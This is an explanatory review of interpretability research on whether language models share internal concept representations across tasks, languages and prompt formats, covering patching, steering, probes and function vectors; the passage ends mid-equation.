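# Testing whether language models share concept representations across tasks

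## What it means for tasks to share a concept

A language model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "Most people in France speak" with "French", and "France is on the continent of" with "Europe". Each answer depends on the country being France. The model might use one internal representation of France for all of these tasks, or a separate one for each kind of question. Its ordinary answers would be the same either way, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, change the model's internal activity while it works on a question and see which answers change.

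If tasks share a representation of a concept, someone who finds it can use it to monitor or alter much of what the model does with that concept. Otherwise, a change that corrects the model's answer on one task may not affect its answers on the others.

### Where a concept could sit in a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information within one position. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

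$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors after that layer's attention update but before its MLP update. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this total, information added by an early layer can still be available to a much later one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

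A direction is a particular pattern across the thousands of numbers in such a vector. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model's activity is roughly a sum of directions that stand for concepts:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how much of that concept is present. If France has a direction, the projection of the activity vector onto it measures roughly how much "France" the vector contains, and adding more of that direction should push the model towards France-related behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts are curved or many-dimensional, and no single direction captures them. They also warn that a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several representations of the concept behind it.

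Two tasks share a representation of France only if the layers that retrieve the answers read the same direction in the vector at "France". Finding the same vector in both tasks is not enough to show this. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so later words can't affect the vector at "France" in "France is on the continent of". It would be exactly the same if the rest of the sentence were about the capital. But a single vector can contain many directions, and the layers that retrieve a capital could read a different one from the layers that retrieve a continent.

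### Reading a concept and using it

The easiest way to look for a concept is to train a probe. A researcher collects activity from many sentences, labels each one (about France, or about some other country) and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activity. High accuracy shows that the concept is readable from the activity, but not that the model uses it. Activity can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting something that tends to accompany the concept. A probe may also memorise which label goes with which word. To allow for that, researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to its own probes.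 The corrected score is a better measure of readability, but it still does not show whether the model uses the concept.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect a model's answers. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to label factual statements true or false, and instructed it to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into thousands of separate features, they listed the features the probe weighted most heavily and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only twelve of the top hundred features on each list were shared. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and random sets about 1%. When the researchers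 chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's features therefore had some effect, but its weights were a poor guide to what drove the answers.

Activity inside a model can also affect its answer even when a probe can barely read the concept from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activity at the objects' positions affected the model's count, although a probe could barely read the number there. In the final layers, a probe could read the number accurately at those positions, but changing the activity no longer affected the answer.

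To find out what a model uses, researchers need an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the model's internal activity made to see how it affects the output. Three kinds of intervention are common in this field.

**Patching** copies activity from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of China is", stores the vector at "China", and inserts it in place of the vector at "France" while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer becomes "Beijing", the copied activity contained something that the capital task uses. Patching at the first layer is hardly different from typing "China" in the prompt, so patches at later layers are more informative. A whole vector also carries everything else the model represents at that position, so researchers often patch only the part that lies along a chosen direction.

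**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that involve the concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. A consistent change in the answers is evidence that the direction has a causal influence. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, since the added vector can disturb several features at once or produce the expected answer through a computation the model does not ordinarily use.

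**Ablation** removes a direction. For a direction $w$, the edited activity is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ and everything at right angles to it untouched. If the model can no longer name the capital, it probably needed something that the edit removed. If it still can, another copy of the information may have carried the answer.

All of these edits can also simply damage the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) includes two checks on edits that turn one concept into another. One is to push the activity equally far in a random direction, which had a much smaller causal effect in all four models tested. The other is to apply the same edit to questions about a third concept, because an edit to France that also changes the model's answer about the capital of Brazil has not isolated France.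 On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the paper's own method scored 0.56 for causal effect, but it also made the model get wrong 21% of the questions about a third concept that it had previously answered correctly.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

A researcher who has found a direction for France and another for China can replace the first with the second in the same way in every prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports such a test with directions from the Jacobian lens, a method that assigns a direction to each token in the vocabulary. The replacement may change a direct report, in which the model names the concept itself, such as the country it has in mind. It may also have a downstream effect, which is a change in an answer that the model must compute from the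 concept without naming it, such as the country's capital.

The tasks may all read one representation of France. They may instead read separate, task-specific ones. Or the direction may represent nothing that the model reasons with, and only make the word "France" more likely to appear in the output. The same replacement should then have different results:

| Hypothesis | Direct report | Downstream effects |
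|---|---|---|
| One representation read by many tasks | Changes to "China" | Change together, to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" |
| Separate representations for separate tasks | Changes only if naming reads the edited direction | Change only in tasks that read the edited direction; the others keep their old answers |
| A direction that only makes a word more likely | Changes to "China" | Stay at "Paris", "French" and "Europe", unless the word "China" intrudes |

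A changed report is therefore weak evidence for sharing, since all three hypotheses allow it. Most of the evidence comes from the answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but these can be ambiguous too. Suppose the researcher found the direction by studying how the model names countries, and the replacement changes the name but not the capital. The capital task may use a separate representation of France, or the direction may only make a word more likely. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs to find another direction that does change the capital.

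A direction that only promotes a word can also produce what looks like a downstream effect. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda calls this "the boring hypothesis", meaning that the edit merely steers the model to say, or not say, a given token. He is concerned about experiments in which the model writes at length. Once the model has written a word, that word becomes part of its input, and everything it writes afterwards may follow from that. A model pushed into writing "China" could then name Beijing as the capital without any change to the representations it uses to recall capitals. The cleanest downstream tests therefore look at the very next token, before the model can write the concept down.

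Nanda also suggests that the model may have a general "Frenchness" direction that yields "Paris" when combined with a direction for capital cities and "France" when combined with one for countries. Replacing France would then change the model's answer from Paris directly, without the model looking up a country's capital. One way to check is to compare the layers at which different changes take effect. A model that works out the country first and then the capital should respond to a change of country at earlier layers than to a change of capital, whereas with a Frenchness direction the two changes should work about equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Anthropic's models, but he saw something like it in some prompts when he and his colleagues repeated the work on a smaller open model.

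Results may not fit a single row of the table. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a graded case in models that answer questions about images. The experiment kept the image and its initial concept fixed and varied the question. Interventions succeeded nearly every time on direct questions, but less consistently on questions that needed a further step. Control improved when the researchers edited a broader set of directions for the same concept, so at least part of the shortfall came from an incomplete edit rather than from separate representations for each task. A model can also use a shared representation of a concept for some tasks and a dedicated one for others. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Gurnee and colleagues' study, describes a model as handling the language of a passage this way, with at least two routes for the same fact.

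### Why many circuits might settle on one direction

Nanda gives a theoretical reason to expect sharing. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to store the intermediate result, 7, even though it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers pass information forward only through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be there. Facts about people and places also pass through the residual stream. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else at the token "Jordan", before later text determines whether the sport or the city is needed.

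Many circuits, meaning groups of model components that jointly carry out a computation, could use the concept "basketball". Many could also produce it, since a mention of any basketball player should lead to the same concept. If each circuit that produced the concept wrote it in a different direction, every circuit that used it would need to recognise all of those directions. Using one direction at each layer avoids this duplication, and Nanda compares it to well-organised software, in which separate parts communicate through an agreed interface. France is another concept that many circuits could produce and use. A mention of champagne can evoke it just as its name can, and questions about capitals, languages and continents all need it.

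Nanda makes an exception for narrow use. If only one circuit ever reads a concept, and only when one other circuit has produced it, the two can use a private direction and need not adopt the common one. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect sharing for widely used concepts and much less reason for specialised ones. It rests on efficiency, and Nanda says that other arrangements are conceivable. Barez and colleagues note that models often hold the same information redundantly across many components, so a common France direction could exist alongside private copies.

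Researchers often call a representation that many processes can read "broadcast". The word comes from global workspace theory, an account of the human mind that the psychologist Bernard Baars began developing in the 1980s. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop its modern form, summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their summary, the brain contains specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work quickly and largely in isolation. Now and then the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so that any of them can act on it. The workspace holds little at once, and information enters it abruptly, in a burst of self-amplifying activity called ignition. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the idea of broadcast but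 point out that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has no clearly separate processors and no loops within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of a piece of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience, and the experiments on shared concepts do not need one, because they test function, such as whether the capital task and the language task read the same France direction.

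## One concept in many languages

Translation is a convenient way to test for shared representations because the word for a concept can change completely while the concept stays the same. A model can't infer from the spelling of "lemon" and "柠檬" that they name the same fruit. If it uses a single representation of LEMON for both words, a researcher should be able to copy that representation from a prompt in one language and have the model use it in another.

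Before anyone tested this with patching, researchers had found a hint of it in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When they converted the model's middle-layer activity directly into words, English words appeared before words in the language it was about to write, whatever the language of the prompt. This showed what could be read from the activity, but not how the model used it. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used patching to investigate that use.

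### The language is settled before the concept

Each of their prompts contains five examples of single-word translation and then an unfinished one. A French-to-Chinese prompt ends with `Français: "citron" - 中文: "`, and the next token should begin the Chinese word for lemon. At the final token, the opening quotation mark, the model has to gather the output language from the examples and the concept from "citron".

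Each trial pairs a source prompt with a target prompt. For example, the source prompt might ask for a translation of "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt for a translation of "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers ran the source prompt, copied the vector at the final quotation mark after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed the target prompt. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, using 200 pairs of prompts. They tracked four possible answers, since the model could output either concept in either output language. For each answer, they summed the probabilities of the first tokens of every word that BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, lists for the concept in that language.

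| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) |

Patching the vector at the final position in the early layers does not change the output. Between layers 12 and 16, a patch changes the output language but not the concept, so the vector must already hold the language but not yet the concept. In later layers it holds both. The researchers also took patches from prompts that paired random words in random languages, so that the model could not infer a translation task. These patches did no harm up to layer 11 either, so the vector at that depth apparently does little more than mark where an answer should go.

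Models do not always determine the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found the opposite order for factual questions. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stretch of layers that yields the right concept in the wrong language is less pronounced, which suggests that the two computations overlap more. The best layer for changing the language also varies. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched the output language of small models by adding a direction for a language. In Qwen 3.5-2B, switching from English to Spanish worked best around layers 5–7 and 17–21, while the reverse worked mostly in the middle layers.

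### Averaging a concept over languages

Two hypotheses fit the patching results. The first is that the model represents language and concept independently. It works out the output language, identifies the concept, and combines the two in the last layers. The second is that language and concept are entangled, so the model has no language-neutral representation of LEMON, only a French lemon, a German lemon and so on. When translating from French to Chinese, it would still work out the output language early, but it would then recognise the French lemon and apply a procedure specific to that language pair.

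In the simplest form of the independent hypothesis, the representation of concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

whose two parts lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so that either can change without the other. Averaging over $n$ languages then gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the concept and language parts of the representations are separable, averaging across languages leaves the concept part $z_C$ unchanged and mixes only the language parts. If they are entangled, the languages share no common $z_C$, so the average is a mixture of language-specific vectors and should be hard for the model to use.

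For this test the researchers moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the last token of the word to be translated. They ran prompts for translating "book" between several pairs of languages, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output. They averaged the vectors at the word for "book" and inserted the average at "citron" (French for "lemon") in the French-to-Chinese prompt. They patched a starting layer and every layer after it, because otherwise the model could recover the concept of lemon from later layers at the same position. They left the examples in the prompt unchanged, so the model could still infer from them that the output should be in Chinese.

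When the patch started at layer 15 or earlier, Llama 2 7B answered with the Chinese word for book. It answered "lemon" when the patch started later, because the final position had already picked up the original concept by then. Patching in the average also made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from a single German-to-Italian prompt did. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts did not help in this way, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not just from smoothing out noise. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model maps some words to the right concept better than others, and that averaging strengthens what they have in common. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

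This is good evidence against strict entanglement, but a milder kind is still possible, in which most of a representation is shared across languages and some of it is specific to one language. Another weakness is that Chinese was both an input language and the language of the answer, so part of the average came from the word the model had to produce.

### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, closed that gap by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. They ran the test on 26 checkpoints (copies saved during pretraining) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. The test covered 398 nouns, and an answer counted only if the whole word was right, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. In the paper's example, the prompt asks the model to translate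 the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers patch in the representation of MILL averaged over other languages, and the patch succeeds if the model answers "moulin", French for "mill". In the actual experiments, the model had to answer in English, Chinese or Russian.

Patching works only if the source languages share a representation of MILL, since otherwise the average would be meaningless, and if the model can get from that representation to a word in the output language. To separate these two requirements, Körner and colleagues compared each patched answer with the model's ordinary translation of the same concept between the same two languages, and looked at what changed when they varied the input or output language. As expected, the input language mattered much less with patching, because the patch replaces the model's representation of the input word. The output language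 still mattered, and patching helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. They interpret this to mean that the model has the concepts but can express them better in some languages than in others.

For most language pairs, patched translation was at least about as accurate as ordinary translation throughout training, starting from the first checkpoint at roughly 48 billion of the model's 4 trillion training tokens. Ordinary translation is easy to match at the very start, when much of the output is gibberish and the model tends to copy the input word instead of translating it. The results therefore suggest only that shared concepts appear about as soon as the model can translate at all. Körner and colleagues had considered that a model might begin with separate concepts for each language and merge them later, but they saw no sign of a long separate stage.

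They also tested whether the shared concepts are simply English ones. For comparison, they took patches from a task in which the model only had to copy an English word. These patches did best at first when the answer was in English. For answers in Chinese and Russian, the average over other languages did as well or better, although English made up half of the training data for most of the run.

The last tenth of training added texts aligned across many languages, whereas earlier parallel texts had mostly paired one language with English. Ordinary translation improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian, and patched answers matched the expected word exactly more often.

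Native speakers then read the patched answers, and their findings complicate the claim that averaging improves translation. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The unpatched model chose "avocado", but with the average it chose "attorney", because other languages do not use one word for both. The unpatched model also copied the French "tour" as an English word, while the patched model gave "tower". Both changes raise the score without making the model a better translator, but they suggest that the average carries the meaning the languages have in common. Many wrong answers were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor", and more answers were at least partly correct than completely wrong. The method did worse with rare words, and for French and Spanish input it produced more errors than leaving the model unpatched.

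The results were similar in two larger models, though these were tested on fewer language pairs. Apertus 8B, whose training data covers more than 1,800 languages, passed the test at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B, whose training data includes other languages mostly by accident, improved more gradually and responded better to the English patch.

### How far language and concept come apart

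If a word's representation is the sum $z_C + z_\ell$, subtracting a language's average vector from its words should make the concepts easier to tell apart. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) tested this on NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, with words from 135 languages. On its measure of concept separation, words presented alone scored 1.15 before the subtraction, barely above the 1.01 expected by chance, and 2.46 after it. The test did not change the model's behaviour, so the result is evidence about how the concepts are arranged, not how the model uses them.

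Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied the language half of the sum. For each of the 28 pairings of eight European languages, they averaged the difference between the output vectors of translated words, that is, the vectors a model uses to score candidate tokens. The result is a direction for a change of language, such as English to French. They compared these directions with an inner product that corrects for correlations across the vocabulary,

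$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma'$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors. A value near zero suggests that one change can happen without the other. In Qwen3-4B, most pairings with no language in common came out near zero. Unrelated directions in so large a space tend to do that anyway, as the researchers point out, so the exceptions are more informative, and those followed the kinship of the languages. Adding a direction moved the scores of individual tokens the expected way but gave little control over the text the model generated. Languages therefore look largely separable, with related ones overlapping. The study did not test directions for concepts such as LEMON.

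A shared concept can also be influenced by the particular languages a model learned from. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, after rotating their English representations to align them. The second language shifted where English concepts lay on scales such as individual versus collective, and the same concept could move towards either end depending on the second language. The averaged-concept test would not detect this influence, because a representation can have it and still be common to many languages.

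### Patching between models that each know one language

A multilingual model might share concepts across languages because one set of weights has to serve them all. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed that constraint by using separate small models, each trained on text in a single language. These models have no weights or vocabulary in common, so nothing forces the direction for LEMON in the English model to match the one in the German model.

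What might match is the arrangement of concepts relative to one another. For each layer the researchers therefore looked for a rotation that carries the English model's vectors onto the German model's. They fitted it on translated sentences, minimising

$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^\top W = I$$

where the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' vectors for the same sentences. The constraint means that $W$ can turn the whole arrangement (or mirror it) but can't stretch or bend it. In the final layer, across all the language pairs they studied, the rotated vector of a new sentence lay closest to that of its translation 88.7% of the time, against 0.2% without rotation.

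They then used the same rotations for patching. The English model processed "The capital of China is", and the researchers rotated its vectors at "China" and substituted them for the vectors at "Frankreich" while the German model processed "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". A trial succeeded if the German word for Beijing became more probable. The 30 countries gave 870 ordered pairs, and the patch succeeded in 85% of them. Patches taken from the German model itself succeeded in 98%, and random vectors in about half. With French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models included, the rotated patch succeeded in 66–85% of trials and the same-model patch in 76–98%.

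Those figures use the starting layer that worked best for each language. With a fixed starting layer, and the same rotations reused for other kinds of question, the English-to-German results were lower:

| Question | Patch from the German model | Rotated English patch | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| Country of a city | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
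| Continent of a country | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| City of a landmark | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

The measure is lenient because it counts any rise in the new answer's probability, even if the old answer remains the most probable. Zhou and colleagues saw this problem with a more flexible mapping, which they dropped because it made both capitals more probable and often increased the original one's probability more.

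The evidence is mixed on whether the rotation is necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, success fell below chance without it. But *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which used models from the same family, reports that unrotated patches steer the answers in the expected direction, most strongly in the early and middle layers. Both papers report that separately trained models end up with compatible concepts. Some of the sharing in multilingual models may therefore come from what the texts describe rather than from the shared weights.

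### What translation cannot show

Translating a word means naming the concept in another language, so it is a direct report in the sense of the earlier hypotheses. A LEMON direction that only made "limone", "citron" and "柠檬" more likely would pass every translation test described here. A representation shared across languages may therefore not be shared across different kinds of computation.

Some experiments test more than whether a model names the right concept. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged concept representations into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the resulting definitions were closer to the correct ones than to those of other concepts. But in any long answer, later words can follow from earlier ones rather than from the inserted representation. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found directions for idiom, metaphor and irony in one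 language and used them to influence writing in others, with gains that varied widely by language and model. Changing how a model writes goes beyond changing which concept it names, but it doesn't require the model to infer anything from the concept.

Experiments with factual questions come closest to showing that a model computes answers from a shared concept. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities through four large models and found them in similar layers whatever the language of the question, though the same direction may not represent a fact in every language. Zhou and colleagues' patch changes the answer to a question about a capital, but it replaces the entire vector at the country's name, from the starting layer to the last. Since models retrieve facts at the name, the vector at "China" may already contain Beijing, and the German model might have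 received the capital directly instead of looking it up from the country. To show that the model computes the answer from a shared concept, a researcher would have to change only the part of the vector that represents the country.

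## One relation in different prompt formats

A relation such as "opposite of" is also a concept, and prompts can present it in very different formats. A prompt can list examples in English ("hot → cold, big → small, clean →"), list them in French, or offer four options marked (a) to (d). As with translation, researchers can test for sharing by taking the representation from one kind of prompt, such as multiple choice, and checking whether it makes the model produce opposites in another.

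This version avoids a weakness of the translation experiments, where the model only had to name the concept that the patch contained. A representation of "opposite of" averaged over many prompts contains no particular answer, so the model still has to apply the relation to a new word to get from "salty" to "sweet".

### Two ways to choose attention heads

Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They called the sum of those heads' outputs a function vector. If a researcher adds the function vector for antonyms while the model processes the bare prompt "fast:", the model tends to answer "slow" without seeing any examples. Function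 vectors also worked in ordinary prose, so Todd and colleagues described them as robust to changes in context.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested how far that robustness goes. They used seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

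To find the heads that affect the answer, they used patching. A clean prompt might read "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", and its corrupted version "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →", which no longer demonstrates any relation. They took a head's average output over clean prompts, $\bar a$, inserted it while the model processed the corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ ("dirty") went up:

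$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Each head's causal score is this causal indirect effect averaged over relations and formats. Most heads score close to zero. The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. The steering experiments use between one and five heads.

The second way of choosing heads is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, Opiełka and colleagues compared the outputs on every pair of prompts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They made an ideal table with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair. A head's score is the rank correlation between its similarities and this table. They call the summed outputs of the top-scoring heads a concept vector.

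The two methods identify different heads, though at similar depths in the network. Their top-20 lists shared at most four heads in each of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 70B even the top-100 lists shared only six.

### Function vectors depend on the format

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. When both came from the same type of format, they were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. A multiple-choice vector for antonyms was much more similar to a multiple-choice vector for categories than to an open-ended vector for antonyms.

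Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, although they kept some trace of the prompt format. This grouping is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose attention heads that produce it.

The function vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model had to answer with a word, as in the open-ended prompts, instead of a letter. Using different heads doesn't fully explain the split either. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were among the ten most influential in every format, but their outputs for the same relation were still nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

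### Steering within and across formats

For the steering test, each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two examples of English-to-French translation, and ended with a new English word. Without steering, the model usually translated the word. The researchers added a multiple of an antonym vector at the last token and measured whether the English antonym became more likely.

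One prompt ended with "salty". Before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The vectors changed the probabilities as follows:

| Source of the vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | first tokens of two French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
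| Multiple-choice English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The other relations and models showed a similar trade-off. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but often lost it when they did not. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects.

The French function vector carried both the relation and a signal to answer in a foreign language. That signal was not specific to French, since vectors from Spanish prompts made the French translation more likely by almost as much. With concept vectors, the prompt determined the language of the answer. When the researchers added a concept vector from English antonym prompts to a Spanish prompt, the Spanish antonym became more likely.

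Concept vectors are much weaker when the prompt contains no examples. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), reported that function vectors reached about 58% in this setting in Llama 3.1 70B, against 2% for concept vectors. Patching also failed to pick out the concept-vector heads, even when the clean and corrupted prompts were in different formats. The researchers conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The experiments do not settle whether the concept-vector heads detect a relation that other heads then carry out or belong to a backup circuit.

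A vector can therefore make a model perform a task without being shared across versions of that task, and a vector that is more stable across versions may have less influence on the answer. How well concept vectors transfer may also depend on the details of the method. The 2025 experiments used fewer relations to choose the heads, and in those experiments concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had hardly any effect.

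### Orthogonal vectors can still do the same job

Near-orthogonality does not rule out sharing. When Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. So something usable passes from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts. The two formats' vectors may share a small component that later layers use, alongside much larger components specific to each format. Steering with the whole vector at ten times its normal strength, as in the "salty" example, would amplify the format components too.

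Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether the cosine similarity between two function vectors predicts whether one can replace the other. The study covered 12 tasks, six models and 4,032 transfers from one wording to another, for example from "The opposite of X is" to "antonym(X) =". It used a simpler kind of function vector, the difference between average activity with and without examples. For the tasks that worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than ten points when the vector came from a different wording. Once Nadaf took the task into account, cosine similarity explained at most about 1% more of the variation in transfer. This shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer, but all of the wordings were open-ended, so the study does not show that vectors transfer to multiple choice.

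Some attention heads are shared across prompt formats and also affect the model's answers. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that give examples of it ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for heads whose output, converted directly into words, describes the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads appeared with both formats. Inserting their average output into the bare prompt "Japan:" improved accuracy by similar amounts whichever format it came from, but output from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. These heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Earlier studies had found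 that function vectors from instructions and from examples rely on mostly different heads, so a model can have both a shared and a format-specific representation of the same task.

### "Previous" and "next"

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found no stable vector for the relations "previous" and "next" in Llama 3.1. Some of their prompts used familiar lists, such as days of the week. Others showed a row of letters or words and asked for the nearest one before or after an asterisk. The best attention head scored 0.16 on their similarity measure, compared with 0.75 for relations like antonym. Yet the 70B model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly.

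The researchers infer that the model uses different strategies for different versions of "next". As further evidence, they tested it on puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and fell to zero as the order became less familiar, which suggests that it had memorised the alphabet rather than learned a general "next". They also note that their method detects only linear representations. Concept vectors worked for multiple-choice antonyms, which also require the model to find its answer in the prompt. This weakens another possible objection, that recalling the day after Monday and searching a row of symbols are hardly the same relation.

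Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used two more similar versions, with the integers 0 to 15 in one and the letters a to p in the other. For each integer, Shan subtracted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activity on a question about the next number from its activity on a question about the previous number. Adding that difference to the model's activity on a question about the next letter should push its answer towards the previous letter. On average, the change covered 55% of the distance between the two answers. A difference taken from the wrong pair of operations covered about 29%, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to "previous" and "next". Only one of the 36 planned combinations passed in both halves of the experiment. The result shows that a model can carry over part of this relation from numbers to letters, but not that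 it has a general vector for the relation.

### Moving a concept between sets of examples

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the format fixed and changed only the examples. Their prompts pair descriptions with words, such as "a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele", and end with a new description for the model to match with a word. With 24 examples, Llama 3.1 70B named the right concept 88% of the time.

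The researchers looked for a subspace, a set of directions, in which the concepts keep the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones. They found one with about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. They then tested whether a change of concept measured with one set of examples would work with another. Suppose the model is about to answer "ukulele" and the researchers want "crepe". They measure the difference between the two concepts in source context $i$, rotate it to fit target context $j$, and add it there:

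$$h^{j}_{\text{ukulele}} \leftarrow h^{j}_{\text{ukulele}} + W^{j} Q\, (W^{i})^{\top}\left(h^{i}_{\text{crepe}} - h^{i}_{\text{ukulele}}\right)$$

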